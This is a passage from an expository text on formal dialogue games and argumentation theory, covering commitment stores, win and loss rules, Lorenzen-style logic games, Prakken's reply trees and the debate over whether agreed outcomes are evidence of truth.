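Forrai then argues against treating clarification as a main goal of persuasion dialogue. He compares goals with biological functions. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but we have hearts because earlier hearts pumped blood, so only pumping is their function. Similarly, clarification is a goal of persuasion dialogue only if it helps explain why people keep having such dialogues. Forrai accepts that greater coherence might be part of the explanation. But clarification also requires people to keep something of their old views, and he sees no additional benefit in that, because a coherent new view would be just as good.

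Forrai adds that people don't clarify their ideas when they argue about practical matters, such as which party to vote for or when to buy property, and wouldn't care if they did. This seems too strong, because George and Bob are arguing about practical politics and Forrai treats George's case as an example of clarification.

Forrai's argument from the rules is better. The rules of critical discussion and PPD specify when a party may keep a view and when it must give it up, but not how to improve it. Forrai considers two rules that might fill the gap. The first would allow only objections that force the other party to refine its position. Nobody could follow this rule, because the other party can always switch to a new position instead. The second would require a party to answer objections by refining its old position, which would be unfair if a new position served the party just as well.

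Much of Walton's original idea survives these objections. Forrai agrees that you clarify your ideas when you discover an assumption you didn't know you were making, and that these cases largely overlap with the ones that interested Walton. He also thinks it is easier to clarify ideas with a partner than alone, because her objections show you where to look. If she accepts your premises but rejects your conclusion, you may both discover that you disagree about something neither of you had mentioned, which is worth knowing even if you never resolve it. Bob's question also helps Bob because it gives him a premise that George will find hard to reject, even if George already knew he was a socialist.

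Walton's later claim that clarification is one of the main goals of persuasion dialogue is harder to defend. In 1993 he had called clarification only a "side-benefit", and Krabbe used almost the same word in 1999.

### Nobody can inspect the dark side

Both games assume that each player has a definite set of dark-side commitments, but nobody in a real conversation has a list of them. If George tells Bob that he isn't committed to state ownership, neither can check whether the rules allowed him to say so.

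Prakken says that a set of rules has a "public semantics" if the legal moves never depend on what the players privately believe. He says PPD lacks this property because of its dark-side commitments. He compares these to the private beliefs of software agents, although a program can look up its own beliefs, while a player in PPD may be unaware of some dark-side commitments. Prakken finds this so hard to model on a computer that he leaves the dark side out of his analysis of PPD. Mackenzie's system and Prakken's own have no dark side.

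Another solution is to question people only about what they have said. *A dialogue model of belief* describes a formal model of examination in which the questioner wins by showing that the respondent's answers are inconsistent, and the respondent wins otherwise. Anyone with a record of the answers can check the result. But a respondent can win by staying consistent while still concealing what he thinks.

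#### Inferring what someone believes

Walton's own proposal, in *A dialogue model of belief*, is to infer people's beliefs from their commitments and behaviour. He follows the philosopher Charles Peirce in treating a belief as something stable that a person holds more or less strongly, is reluctant to give up, and acts on. To find out whether someone believes a statement, you can ask them, look at what they have said before, and look at what they have done. You then choose the explanation that best fits the evidence. In the basic form of the inference, a person probably believes a statement if the person

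1. is committed to it in the dialogue;
2. doesn't easily withdraw it under critical questioning;
3. uses it as a premise when arguing and when deciding what to do.

Before drawing the conclusion, a questioner should ask whether the statement fits the person's other commitments, what evidence the person can give for it, and whether something else would explain the commitment. The questioner can use a similar inference to judge which of two beliefs the person holds more strongly.

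Walton gives an example of why actions matter. Smith has often told his wife that family comes before work. During an important business negotiation, he hears that his young daughter is ill at day care and argues that he should stay in the meeting. His wife may infer that he is more committed to his job than to his family. His argument for staying is some evidence of this, but he may have decided that somebody else could look after the girl this once.

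The three conditions do not reliably separate sincere people from good liars. A guilty defendant can refuse to withdraw his claim of innocence and build his whole defence on it, just as an innocent one would. To tell them apart, the jury needs other evidence, such as a conflict between his story and what he did.

Walton accepts that it is usually impossible to prove what someone believes, and that people often don't know their own beliefs. He notes that designers of multi-agent software systems have a similar problem, because different teams build the agents and nobody can see inside all of them. Even if someone could, a clever designer could build an agent that passed any test of its internal states. Cross-examining an AI debater can therefore expose contradictions in its answers, but it can't prove what the system believes.

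## How a dialogue is won, lost or left undecided

Exposing a contradiction in someone's answers wins nothing unless the rules attach a result to it. The simplest rule goes by the commitment stores alone, and Prakken calls a game with this rule *pure persuasion*. If *t* is the thesis and *d* is the dialogue so far, then

- the proponent wins if *t* is in both *C*ₚ(*d*) and *C*ₒ(*d*), because the opponent has conceded it;
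- the opponent wins if *t* is in neither, because the proponent has retracted it.

At the start, *t* is only in the proponent's store, so neither party has won. The dialogue ends as soon as one of the conditions holds, and the party that has kept its original view wins.

By this rule, Paul and Olga's dialogue about the car ends with a win for Olga at P11, when Paul withdraws his claim that the car is safe. But Olga had also claimed that the car is *not* safe, and Paul never conceded that, so neither of them wins on her thesis.

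Other dialogues have no winner. PPD stops after a set number of turns, whether or not anyone has given in. If White and Black had stopped after two turns each, neither would have won on the car park or the street closure. DiaLaw, Arno Lodder's game for legal disputes, avoids such draws by continuing until each player shares all of the other's commitments, but two stubborn players may never finish.

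A game can also end in a draw because its rules kept the better argument from being made. Prakken describes such a game between two software agents. In words, the first agent knows that it is Tuesday and that the museum opens on Tuesdays, and the second has only a weaker belief that the museum is closed.

1. The first agent claims that the museum is open.
2. The second claims that it is closed.
3. The first asks why.
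4. The second has no reason to give except the claim itself.

The agents may not repeat moves, so the dialogue ends there without agreement. The first agent never gets to mention the opening days.

### Losing without giving in

Prakken contrasts pure persuasion with *conflict resolution*, in which a party can lose while still holding its view. In a criminal trial, for example, the court can convict a suspect who still maintains his innocence.

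A rule can determine the winner in place of a judge. Thomas Gordon's Pleadings Game models the stage of a civil case before the trial, when the parties find out what they disagree about. Whatever one side claims and the other concedes goes into a shared background theory. If any issues remain at the end, the game has no winner and the case goes to court. Otherwise, the plaintiff wins if the background theory supports his main claim, and the defendant wins if it doesn't.

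Barth and Krabbe (1982), in *From Axiom to Dialogue*, treat resolving conflicts as the goal of logic. They count a conflict as resolved when the thesis, the doubt about it or one of the opponent's concessions is withdrawn, and also when a party dies. Krabbe (1982) reprints their rules in *Studies in Dialogical Logic*. Under these rules, if one side makes an illegal move, the other may leave without losing. In a stricter version, the offender loses all rights in the discussion, so a debater who has broken no rules wins if the other side insults her, has her fired or sends her to an asylum.

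### How the rules can force a loss

In an ordinary discussion, neither side can force the other to give in. Prakken (2005) points out in *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* that people rarely run out of replies, because they learn from each other, ask third parties and look things up as they argue. A dialogue game therefore has to limit the replies it allows to make a forced loss possible.

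In Lorenzen-style games, the opponent begins with a fixed set of concessions, and the parties argue only about whether the thesis follows from them. Each attack breaks a statement into smaller parts.

| Statement | How the other player attacks it | How the speaker can defend it |
|---|---|---|
| *A* and *B* | Asks for one half, and chooses which | States that half |
| *A* or *B* | Asks which half | States either half, and chooses which |
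| If *A*, then *B* | States *A* | States *B* |
| Not *A* | States *A* | Has no direct defence, and can only attack in return |

The players stop breaking sentences down when they reach simple ones, which contain no "and", "or", "if" or "not". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the proponent may state a simple sentence only after the opponent has stated it, while the opponent may state one first. The proponent therefore can't bring in facts of his own and has to build his case from what she has granted. A player who has no move left loses.

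In the two games below, Peter is the proponent and Olga is the opponent. A simple thesis is an exception to the rule because Peter has to state it to start the game. He can defend it only by replying "You said so yourself!" once Olga has stated it too.

#### A game the proponent wins

Let *p* be "Anna took the bus", *q* "Anna took the train" and *r* "Anna is in town". Olga has conceded "*p* or *q*", "if *p*, then *r*" and "if *q*, then *r*". Peter's thesis is *r*.

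| Move | Player | If Olga chooses the bus | If Olga chooses the train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Olga | Asks Peter to defend *r* | Asks Peter to defend *r* |
| 2 | Peter | Asks which half of "*p* or *q*" she accepts | Asks which half of "*p* or *q*" she accepts |
| 3 | Olga | States *p* | States *q* |
| 4 | Peter | States *p*, to attack "if *p*, then *r*" | States *q*, to attack "if *q*, then *r*" |
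| 5 | Olga | States *r* | States *r* |
| 6 | Peter | "You said so yourself!" | "You said so yourself!" |

Peter can't attack either conditional at move 2 because Olga hasn't yet stated *p* or *q*, so he has to make her choose first. At move 5, instead of stating *r*, she could challenge the sentence he has just used, but it is her own sentence from move 3, so he would defeat her with the same retort.

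#### A game the proponent loses

Now let *p* be "it rained last night" and *q* "the street is wet". Olga has conceded "if *p*, then *q*" and *q*, and Peter's thesis is *p*. She asks him to defend it, and he has nothing to say:

- he can't reply "You said so yourself!", because she has never stated *p*;
- he can't attack "if *p*, then *q*", because he would have to state *p*, which she hasn't conceded;
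- he can't attack *q*, because it is a simple sentence and contains nothing to break down.

Peter has run out of moves, so he loses. He made the common mistake of arguing from a consequence back to one of its possible causes. It may well have rained, but a street-cleaning lorry would also have left the street wet, and nothing Olga granted rules that out.

#### Going back to try another move

Barth and Krabbe's version is a little looser. The proponent may state a simple sentence before the opponent does, but if she challenges it, "You said so yourself!" is still his only direct defence. Players may also go back and replace an earlier move, but they must then admit that they have lost the line they abandon. Both features appear in an example from Krabbe's dissertation, in which another Olga argues with the Pope. She has conceded that if there is matter there is mind, and that if there is mind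 God exists. His thesis is that if there is matter, God exists.

| Stage | Player | Move | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Olga | Grants, for the sake of argument, that there is matter | Attacks the thesis |
| 2 | Pope | States that God exists | Defends the thesis |
| 3 | Olga | Challenges this | Attacks stage 2 |
| 4 | Pope | States that there is matter | Attacks her first concession |
| 5 | Olga | Challenges this | Attacks stage 4 |
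| 6 | Pope | "You said so yourself!" | Wins this line |
| 7 | Olga | Goes back and answers stage 4 with "there is mind" | Defends her first concession |
| 8 | Pope | States that there is mind | Attacks her second concession |
| 9 | Olga | States that God exists | Defends her second concession |
| 10 | Pope | "You said so yourself!" | Wins this line too |

This freedom lets the proponent make mistakes. In the game about Anna, Peter could now state *p* at move 2, before Olga has chosen between the bus and the train. She would challenge it, and when he asked her to choose, she would pick the train. He would then be defending a bus journey she never conceded, and would lose that line even though his thesis follows from her concessions. He would have to go back and ask his questions in the right order.

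To prevent endless repetition, Krabbe's rules forbid players to open a new line with the same move as before. The proponent also may not repeat a sentence that the opponent has just challenged until she has granted something new. Peter also loses the game about the rain under this rule, because he would have to repeat his own thesis to attack the opponent's conditional.

If time runs out, the result of the last completed line decides the discussion. If the players have completed no line, the opponent wins, so there are no draws. The loser must acknowledge the winner, and a loser who refuses counts as irrational under the rules. A winner who says that the other side lost must add that the loser argued rationally throughout. These duties demand less than the concluding rule of a critical discussion, since a losing proponent may acknowledge defeat and still believe the thesis.

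### Winning strategies and logical consequence

A player may win a single game because the other side played badly, so the main theorem about these games concerns winning strategies. *Dialogical proof theory* explains that a thesis is a logical consequence of the opponent's concessions exactly when the proponent has a winning strategy for it.

The table for the game about Anna shows such a strategy, because it gives Peter a winning reply whichever way Olga chooses. It therefore amounts to a proof that *r* follows from her three concessions. In the game about the rain he has no winning strategy, so *p* doesn't follow from what Olga concedes there. Genot and Jacot trace the idea to Wittgenstein, who suggested in the 1930s that having a proof is like winning a game.

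Barth and Krabbe prove the theorem for propositional logic in three steps that form a circle. They show that a winning strategy can be turned into a formal proof, that anything formally provable holds under every assignment of truth values (or passes the corresponding test for weaker logics), and that anything that holds in this way has a winning strategy.

Whether a thesis follows from the concessions depends on the rules of the game. Lorenzen first designed his games for intuitionistic logic, which doesn't accept "*A* or not *A*" as a general law. Suppose Peter's thesis is "it rained or it did not rain", and Olga has conceded nothing. She asks which half he will defend.

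- If he says that it rained, she challenges him, and he has no defence.
- If he says that it did not rain, she attacks by stating that it did. He again has no defence.

Peter loses either way. His thesis is valid in classical logic, and to get that logic Barth and Krabbe let the proponent go back to an answer he passed over. Peter first says that it did not rain. When Olga states that it did, he switches to the other half of his thesis, that it rained, and if she challenges that, he replies "You said so yourself!" In these terms, the two schools of logic disagree about whether a debater may change his answer after hearing the objection.

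The theorem is a strong but narrow result. It guarantees that the games correctly test what follows from the concessions, but it does not establish whether the concessions are true.

### Rigorous persuasion dialogue

Walton and Krabbe adapted these games in their rigorous persuasion dialogue (RPD). Devereux and Reed's *Strategic Argumentation in Rigorous Persuasion Dialogue* describes its basic version. The proponent always has the initiative, and the opponent can only concede or challenge what he asserts. She can't withdraw a concession. She loses if she concedes the thesis. She also loses if she contradicts herself, for example by challenging a statement she has already conceded, because in propositional logic a contradiction implies every statement, including the thesis.

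The proponent can question the opponent about her existing commitments. He can also raise a new statement, which she must concede or challenge, but only a limited number of times. After that, he has to work with what she has already said.

Clever questioning gains the proponent little against an opponent who reasons perfectly, because she can work out how each new statement relates to her beliefs. It helps mainly against someone who overlooks a contradiction. Devereux and Reed therefore designed a variant in which further information can defeat an argument, and a proponent can spoil a case he could have won.

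Their example uses letters, but the same problem could arise over a picnic. Peter says that the picnic will go ahead. Olga objects that the park is closed because of fire risk. Peter could answer that the council reopened it this morning. Instead he says that two days of heavy rain have ended the fire risk. Olga hadn't known about the rain, and now has a better reason to expect no picnic. In Devereux and Reed's game, Peter can first ask what she thinks would stop a picnic, to find out which answer to avoid.

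#### Breaking a stalemate

Rigorous persuasion dialogue (RPD) is too strict for a whole discussion, because people have to be able to change their minds. Walton and Krabbe use it within permissive persuasion dialogue (PPD), when the parties disagree about what one of them is already committed to.

Suppose in a relaxed discussion Olga has granted all three statements about Anna, but won't accept that Anna is in town because she doesn't see that it follows. Peter may demand a rigorous game on that point. If he loses, the relaxed discussion resumes where it left off. If he wins, Olga must concede that Anna is in town. Krabbe's rule lets her retract such a concession only if she also retracts at least one of the concessions she brought into the rigorous game and Peter used to win it.

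The rule makes Olga either accept the conclusion or change her position. But under Krabbe's wording, the concessions she may withdraw depend on the moves the players happened to make. If she chose the bus at move 3, Peter won with "*p* or *q*" and "if *p*, then *r*", without using "if *q*, then *r*". She therefore couldn't escape the conclusion by withdrawing the claim about the train, even if she had just remembered that the train doesn't stop in town. Yet without that claim, her other two concessions no longer imply that Anna is there. It would be fairer to let her withdraw any concession that Peter's *strategy* needed, which here means any of the three.

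### Who is winning so far?

Rigorous games can force a result because they leave out most of what people argue about. Paul and Olga could not settle by logic alone whether newspapers are reliable. For arguments like theirs, Prakken proposes computing who is ahead at any point. This method is meant for discussions that end because the parties run out of time or agree to stop, where a player could otherwise avoid losing by never giving in.

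Every move after the first must reply to one earlier move by the other player, either by attacking it or by surrendering to it.

| Earlier move | Replies that attack it | Replies that surrender to it |
|---|---|---|
| A claim | Ask why | Concede the claim |
| "Why?" | Give an argument | Retract the claim |
| An argument | Ask why about a premise, or give a counterargument that defeats it | Concede a premise or the conclusion |

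The replies form a tree with the proponent's first move at its root. Each attacking move in the tree is either "in" or "out":

- a move is *in* if the other player has surrendered to it, or if every attack on it is out;
- otherwise it is *out*, which means that at least one attack on it is in.

A move that nobody has answered is "in." The current winner is the proponent if his first move is in, and the opponent if it is out. An opponent who concedes one premise has not surrendered to the whole argument, since he may still attack other parts of it.

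In the dialogue about the car, Olga introduced her objections with a separate claim at O5, which Paul questioned at P6. In Prakken's game, she attacks his argument directly, so those two moves are left out. Her points about the newspapers (O7) and the top speed (O10) both become counterarguments to Paul's argument from the airbag (P3). The other moves keep their numbers.

| After | P1: car is safe | O2: why? | P3: airbag | O7: faulty airbags | P9: newspapers unreliable | O10: top speed | Current winner |
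|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | in | | | | | | Paul |
| O2 | out | in | | | | | Olga |
| P3 | in | out | in | | | | Paul |
| O7 | out | in | out | in | | | Olga |
| P9 | in | out | in | out | in | | Paul |
| O10 | out | in | out | out | in | in | Olga |

The concessions at O4 and P8 change nothing, because each grants only a premise. At P9 Paul defeats Olga's objection about the newspapers. This restores his airbag argument, which answers her "why?", so his claim is in again. Olga never replies to P9, and she doesn't need to, because O10 attacks the airbag argument separately and one successful attack is enough to defeat it. When Paul retracts his claim at P11, he surrenders to O2 and can no longer overturn her lead.

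If he had cited the consumer magazine instead, as he does in Walton's variant, he would have defeated O10 and taken the lead again. Olga could then have gone back to P9 and defended the newspapers. Prakken says the player who is behind has a "burden to attack". A player who has not met this burden when the discussion stops loses without having conceded anything.

The tree can also keep a discussion on topic. In a stricter version of the game, an attack is legal only if knocking out its target would put the speaker in the lead. After O10, Paul may not argue against the newspaper reports again, because O7 is already out and another attack on it would leave him behind. He has to answer the point about the car's speed or find a different argument that the car is safe.

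Prakken also studies whether the exchanged arguments really favour the current winner. He can prove that they do only for players who overlook nothing. For example, two of the proponent's arguments may together supply the premises for an objection to his claim, though neither does so alone. If the opponent doesn't notice, the tree contains no such objection, and the proponent stays in the lead.

### The player who keeps asking why

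The reply tree also makes it easy to stall. "Why?" counts as an attack, and asking it takes no knowledge. After P9 Olga could have asked why newspapers are unreliable on technical matters, and that question alone would have put her ahead. Whatever Paul answered, she could have asked why again. Prakken calls this "filibustering" and accepts it as a weakness of his game. Pure persuasion has a milder version of the problem, because a player who keeps asking never has to concede and can at least avoid losing.

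One remedy is to give the parties a *context*, a body of knowledge that neither may dispute. In a legal case it might contain the relevant laws, and in a discussion about a broken machine, a description of how the machine works. If every argument has to end in premises from the context, the questions must eventually stop. This works well where such a body of knowledge exists, but Paul and Olga would first have to agree on what it contains, and they might disagree about newspapers again.

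Another remedy is to forbid repetition. This alone does little to stop a persistent questioner, because each answer supplies a new premise to ask about. It works when the players have a limited stock of premises, like the software agents that disagreed about the museum. Prakken replays the dialogue about the car under the agents' rules. Olga grants that the car has an airbag and asks why that makes it safe. Paul's agent has no further reason, so it can only offer the same statement as support for itself. The ban on repetition then ends the dialogue without agreement, which may be all that a player who was stalling wanted.

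A time limit has a similar defect, and combined with the reply tree it could reward stalling, because Olga wins if her last "why?" is still unanswered when time runs out.

The remaining remedies involve someone outside the dialogue. In the Pleadings Game, a party can answer a challenge with another challenge, which leaves the disputed claim for the court to decide. Prakken's other suggestion is to let a third party reverse the burden of proof. Olga would then have to argue that newspapers *are* reliable on technical matters, and if she had no argument, asking why would no longer help her.

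## Whether an outcome reached by the rules is evidence of truth

Suppose Nora claims that Australia's parliament meets in Sydney, and Omar doubts it.

| Move | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nora claims that Australia's parliament meets in Sydney. |
| 2 | Omar asks why. |
| 3 | Nora answers that Sydney is the capital, and that the parliament meets in the capital. |
| 4 | Omar grants both points. He has always thought that Sydney was the capital. |
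| 5 | Omar concedes the thesis. |

Both players have followed the rules. They accept the premises, and the conclusion follows from them, so the concluding rule of a critical discussion requires Omar to give up his doubt. Nora would also win the rigorous game. But the capital is Canberra, and the parliament meets there.

A win for the proponent might show any of three things:

- that the thesis follows from what the opponent conceded, as it does here;
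- that the parties now agree, as they do here;
- that the thesis is true, which here it isn't.

A party can also lose while defending a true thesis. The proponent in Visser's game about the delayed train had to withdraw his argument, but he may well have been late.

An outcome doesn't have to guarantee truth to be evidence of it. It is enough that proponents win more often when their theses are true than when they are false:

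P(win | thesis true) > P(win | thesis false)

If proponents won 80% of dialogues about true theses and 40% of dialogues about false ones, a win would double the odds that the thesis is true. An observer who was 50% confident in the thesis should then be about 67% confident. If the two rates were equal, a win should not change the observer's confidence. These rates depend on the rules, but also on who is arguing, what they know and how hard they look for objections.

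### What the theorems guarantee

In pure persuasion, if the proponent wins, both parties are by definition committed to the thesis. Prakken notes that connecting an outcome with what the parties believe requires assumptions about their beliefs and how they reason.

*On the Outcomes of Formal Inter-agent Dialogues* (Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud, 2003) makes strong assumptions about its software agents. They rank their beliefs by strength, and both agents use the same ranking. An argument is a consistent set of beliefs that logically implies a conclusion, with every belief needed to imply it, and it is as strong as its weakest belief. It is *acceptable* if it survives every counterargument, either because it is stronger or because other arguments defeat the counterargument. The agents assert and accept only claims for which they have an acceptable argument, based on their own beliefs and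 whatever the other agent has stated. An agent therefore can't deliberately mislead the other into accepting a claim when it has a better argument against that claim.

Even so, two of these agents can agree on something that their beliefs, taken together, count against. Parsons and colleagues prove this with an example in letters, which might concern a shop:

| Agent | What it believes |
|---|---|
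| First | It is Saturday. If it is Saturday, the shop is open. The owner's van isn't outside. |
| Second | If the owner's van isn't outside, the shop is closed. |

Both beliefs about the van are stronger than the beliefs about Saturday. The first agent claims that the shop is open and can support this by pointing out that it is Saturday. The second has no argument against the claim and accepts it. The first agent doesn't mention the van because it doesn't know that the van matters, and the second doesn't know that the van is missing. If they pooled their beliefs, they would have a strong argument that the shop is closed.

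The order of the arguments can also affect the outcome. Suppose a detective wants to convince a colleague that the gardener was in the house. Footprints in the hall lead her to think that he came in by the front door, but also that he came in by the back door. Her colleague believes that he used the front door and can't have used both. If she argues from the front door, the colleague accepts her conclusion. If she starts with the back door, she gives him grounds to object to both arguments, and he won't accept the conclusion even if she then switches to the front door, although the gardener was in the house whichever door he used.

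Parsons and colleagues describe two attitudes to these results. A designer who wants agents with some rhetorical skill will be pleased that tactics matter. A designer who thinks of a dialogue as something like an auction will not be pleased, because the result of a good auction depends on what the bidders think the goods are worth, not on the order of the bids. Anyone who wants to treat the outcome of a dialogue as evidence should agree with the second designer.

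They prove that the order of assertions doesn't matter if and only if the agents accept all and only the claims that their pooled beliefs support. Both agents could achieve this by stating everything they believe, but that takes a long time. Stating only what is relevant would be better, but a belief's relevance may emerge late, as with the van. The best method they offer is for agents to answer a challenge with every argument they have, put forward every possible next step, and stop taking turns.

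Parsons and McBurney (2002), in *Argumentation-based dialogues for agent co-ordination*, prove a more encouraging result about agents of the same cautious kind. One agent proposes a plan with its reasons, and the other accepts it or gives a counterargument. After a counterargument, the proposer has to find another plan for the same goal or admit that it has nothing to add. If they agree, the plan is acceptable to both. If they fail, the other agent would have rejected every plan the proposer could have built from its own beliefs and what the other agent had told it. The proposer might have found an acceptable plan if the other agent had said more.

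These guarantees depend on the agents' information staying fixed. Prakken's *Relating Protocols for Dynamic Dispute with Logics for Defeasible Argumentation* finds that some rules that work well with fixed information become unsound or unfair when the information changes during the dispute, as it does in most human arguments. Fan and Toni's *A General Framework for Sound Assumption-based Argumentation Dialogues* proves that the outcomes of its dialogues are sound under three standard definitions of which arguments survive attack.

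None of these theorems would have helped Nora and Omar. They could have told each other everything they believed and still agreed on Sydney, because they shared the mistake.

### The epistemic objection

Some philosophers think cases like this show that the theory of critical discussion has the wrong aim. Christoph Lumer (2006), in *Pragma-Dialectics And The Function Of Argumentation*, argues that the theory aims at *unqualified consensus*, an agreement that doesn't have to meet any further standard. He complains that van Eemeren and Grootendorst repeatedly state this aim but hardly defend it, beyond remarking that people who never resolve their differences become intellectually isolated. Lumer replies that people may become isolated because they are right, and gives Galileo and the logician Gottlob Frege as examples.

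Lumer has a different explanation of why disagreement matters. If two people hold conflicting opinions, at least one of them is wrong, and people with false beliefs tend to miss their goals. Resolving the disagreement solves this problem only if they settle on the true opinion. He thinks an unqualified consensus may be true, but only by chance.

Lumer takes an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. If only agreement mattered, two people who disagree could hire a mediator, who would secretly find out which of them gives in more easily and try to persuade that one. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst would not allow this. They require arguments, logic and checks on disputed premises, all of which Lumer counts as elements of a concern for truth. But in their theory, the rules bind the parties only because they adopt them. Goldman and two other philosophers, Harvey Siegel and John Biro, had pointed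 out that people could also adopt bad rules. They might agree to reason by the gambler's fallacy and conclude that black is more likely at roulette after a run of reds, or to admit only arguments with an even number of premises. Lumer holds that whether a rule leads from truths to truths is a matter of fact, like whether a machine works.

Lumer also objects that in the simplest kind of critical discussion, the opponent may doubt the thesis and the reasons for it but may not argue that they are false. This keeps the opponent from contributing what he or she knows. If Omar had spent a week in Canberra, he could have asked Nora for more reasons but could not have used his visit as a counterargument. In a mixed discussion, he could have defended a thesis of his own.

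Lumer's remedy is to aim for *justified consensus*, in which the parties share a conclusion and ideally also a good justification for it. This is a better aim, but the parties can still agree on something false. Nora and Omar might each have read in a usually reliable book that Sydney was the capital. Their belief would be justified by most standards and still false. Lumer allows for this by saying that justification is systematically, though not strictly, connected to truth. Requiring justification should therefore raise the share of winning theses that are true.

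#### The critical rationalist reply

Pragma-dialecticians have a reason for leaving justification out. They follow critical rationalism, the view associated with Karl Popper that we can criticise beliefs but never finally justify them. The German philosopher Hans Albert argued for it with what he called the Münchhausen trilemma, after the baron who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. Someone who tries to justify every belief must

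- give reasons for the reasons without end,
- argue in a circle, or
- stop somewhere arbitrarily.

On this view, every agreement stays open to challenge. Nora's success entitles her to maintain her thesis against Omar, but the theory already forbids her to call it true for that reason, and anyone can reopen the discussion by consulting an atlas.

Lumer thinks the trilemma rests on a hidden assumption that the only way to justify a belief is to deduce it from beliefs already justified. Observation works differently, since someone who sees the parliament in session in Canberra doesn't first need to justify a premise. A critical rationalist can correctly reply that observers make mistakes too, but a belief that might be mistaken can still have much better support than a guess.

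The reply also has a practical weakness. If an agreement has standing because it remains open to criticism, that standing depends heavily on whether anyone criticises it. The rules protected Omar's right to question whether Sydney was the capital, but he didn't, because he also believed it was.

#### Siegel and Biro against Garssen and van Laar

In *Rationality, Reasonableness, And Critical Rationalism*, Siegel and Biro (2006) share the pragma-dialecticians' commitment to reasonableness but think the pragma-dialectical account of it is poor. Their two main objections are that the theory isn't genuinely normative, and that it rejects justification too hastily and then accepts some arguments as sound anyway.

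In *A Pragma-Dialectical Response to Objectivist Epistemic Challenges*, Garssen and van Laar (2010) answer that resolving a difference of opinion can be a normative aim, because the rules determine which ways of resolving it are acceptable. They also define argument without mentioning justification, so they see no inconsistency in calling some arguments sound.

This shows that the theory has standards, but so does chess, and a well-played game of chess proves nothing about the world. Siegel and Biro reply that their opponents have conceded the main point, because on the pragma-dialectical account a discussion tests a thesis only against particular starting points, and these are "up to individual disputants to create". The parties can therefore follow every rule and still reach a conclusion they have no good reason to believe. Siegel and Biro are right about this, but it is an objection only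 if a theory of discussion ought to guarantee justified belief, which pragma-dialecticians deny.

The philosopher David Botting sees a concern for knowledge in the theory's definition, because it refers to what would convince a reasonable judge. He mentions Huss, a stricter defender of consensus, who wants to remove the judge for that reason. The dispute continued when Garssen (2023) defended the theory against Siegel's claim that norms of knowledge come before other norms of argument. Siegel replied to Garssen and three other critics in *Arguing About Arguing With Arguments* (2024).

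### Hamblin's case for acceptance

Hamblin had argued long before this that accepted premises are enough for a good argument in practice. Ralph Johnson's *Wittgenstein’s Influence On Hamblin’s Concept Of ‘Dialectical’* (2010) sets out Hamblin's reasoning. People usually have to act and argue on less than knowledge. To convince somebody, you need premises they accept, and an argument from other premises will fail even if it is valid and its premises are true. Hamblin expected purists to accuse him of accepting too low a standard, and answered that arguments have different purposes, each with its own standards.

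Hamblin also thought that logicians who judge arguments by the truth of their premises adopt a "God's-eye view", as if they stood outside the discussion and could see the facts. *The Coherence of Hamblin's Fallacies* (Johnson, 2011) quotes him as calling it "totally misleading" to treat a formal proof as the model of rational argument.

His point applies to Nora and Omar. If someone had told them to use only true premises, they would have used the same premises, because they thought Sydney was the capital. A participant can't distinguish the premises she accepts from the ones that are true.

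But she can separate the premises she has checked from those she hasn't. Nora could have done this without a God's-eye view, by asking herself where she got the idea that Sydney was the capital or by looking at a map. According to Johnson, Hamblin required only that the other party accept a premise, while Aristotle wanted dialectical arguments to start from premises that people generally believe or that the learned endorse. A geographer would have rejected Nora's premise.

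### Investigating instead of persuading

Perhaps Nora and Omar should not have been trying to persuade each other at all. Blair (2006), in *Investigations And The Critical Discussion Model*, describes a different use of argument, which he calls an epistemic investigation. It begins with a question that has several plausible answers, and nobody has to hold any of them. The investigators

- collect the arguments for and against each answer;
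- look for objections to those arguments, and for replies to the objections;
- drop or repair the arguments that fail;
- revise the answers themselves if necessary;
- judge which answer has the best support.

The investigators repeat the middle steps as long as their resources allow. Every investigator argues on both sides, and nobody tries to win. They may use any evidence they can find, whereas the parties to a critical discussion use premises they have agreed on. The burden of proof is also different. An argument stands until someone gives a reason against it, because otherwise the investigators would have to support their reasons forever. But all of them have a duty to look for reasons against it.

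That duty might have kept Nora and Omar from their mistake. They would have started by asking where the parliament meets, listed Canberra as a possible answer, and looked for evidence for it. In a critical discussion, by contrast, an opponent may accept the first argument offered.

Each step of an investigation can still be analysed as a small critical discussion, with one answer as the thesis and its critic as the opponent. Blair therefore calls the model a chameleon. Within pragma-dialectics, it describes two people resolving a disagreement from agreed premises. When theorists apply it more widely, they drop those assumptions without saying so and keep only the exchange of arguments for and against. Blair accepts the wider model but not the claim that all argument aims at resolving a disagreement. He argues that an undecided person isn't disagreeing with herself, because she has no opinion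 yet.

### Betz's simulated debates

The philosopher Gregor Betz used computer simulations to study whether debate brings people closer to the truth. In *Debate Dynamics* (2012), a debate concerns a fixed set of *n* sentences, and a complete *position* marks each sentence true or false. Every argument rules out some positions, because nobody may accept its premises and reject its conclusion. The positions that remain are *coherent*. If σ of them are left, the *inferential density* of the debate is

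*D* = (*n* − log₂ σ) / *n*

It is 0 before anyone has argued and 1 when only one position is left.

Nora and Omar's subject gives a small example with three sentences and therefore eight positions. Take it as settled that the parliament meets in the capital and in its own building. Someone argues that Sydney is the capital, so the parliament meets in Sydney. This rules out two positions. Someone else argues that the parliament building is in Canberra, so the parliament doesn't meet in Sydney. This rules out two more and leaves four:

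| Sydney is the capital | The parliament meets in Sydney | The building is in Canberra | |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | False | Nora and Omar's position |
| False | True | False | |
| False | False | True | The truth |
| False | False | False | |

The density is now (3 − 2)/3, or one third. Nora and Omar's mistaken position is still coherent, and so is the true one. If they see a photograph of the parliament building in Canberra, only one of the four positions fits it, and they have to give up both of their claims about Sydney.

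In the simulations, agents start with different positions and put forward one argument after another. When an argument makes an agent's position incoherent, the agent moves to the nearest coherent one, changing as few sentences as possible. Betz compared four ways of choosing arguments:

| Strategy | Whose premises the speaker uses | What the speaker concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Fortify | The speaker's own | Something the speaker already accepts |
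| Attack | The speaker's own | Something the opponent rejects |
| Convert | The opponent's | Something the speaker already accepts |
| Undercut | The opponent's | Something the opponent rejects |

Agreement was a poor sign of truth early in a debate, when few arguments constrained the positions, and became a good one as more arguments did. Agents also tended to reach agreement sooner if they argued from their opponents' premises, which commitment stores help a player to do.

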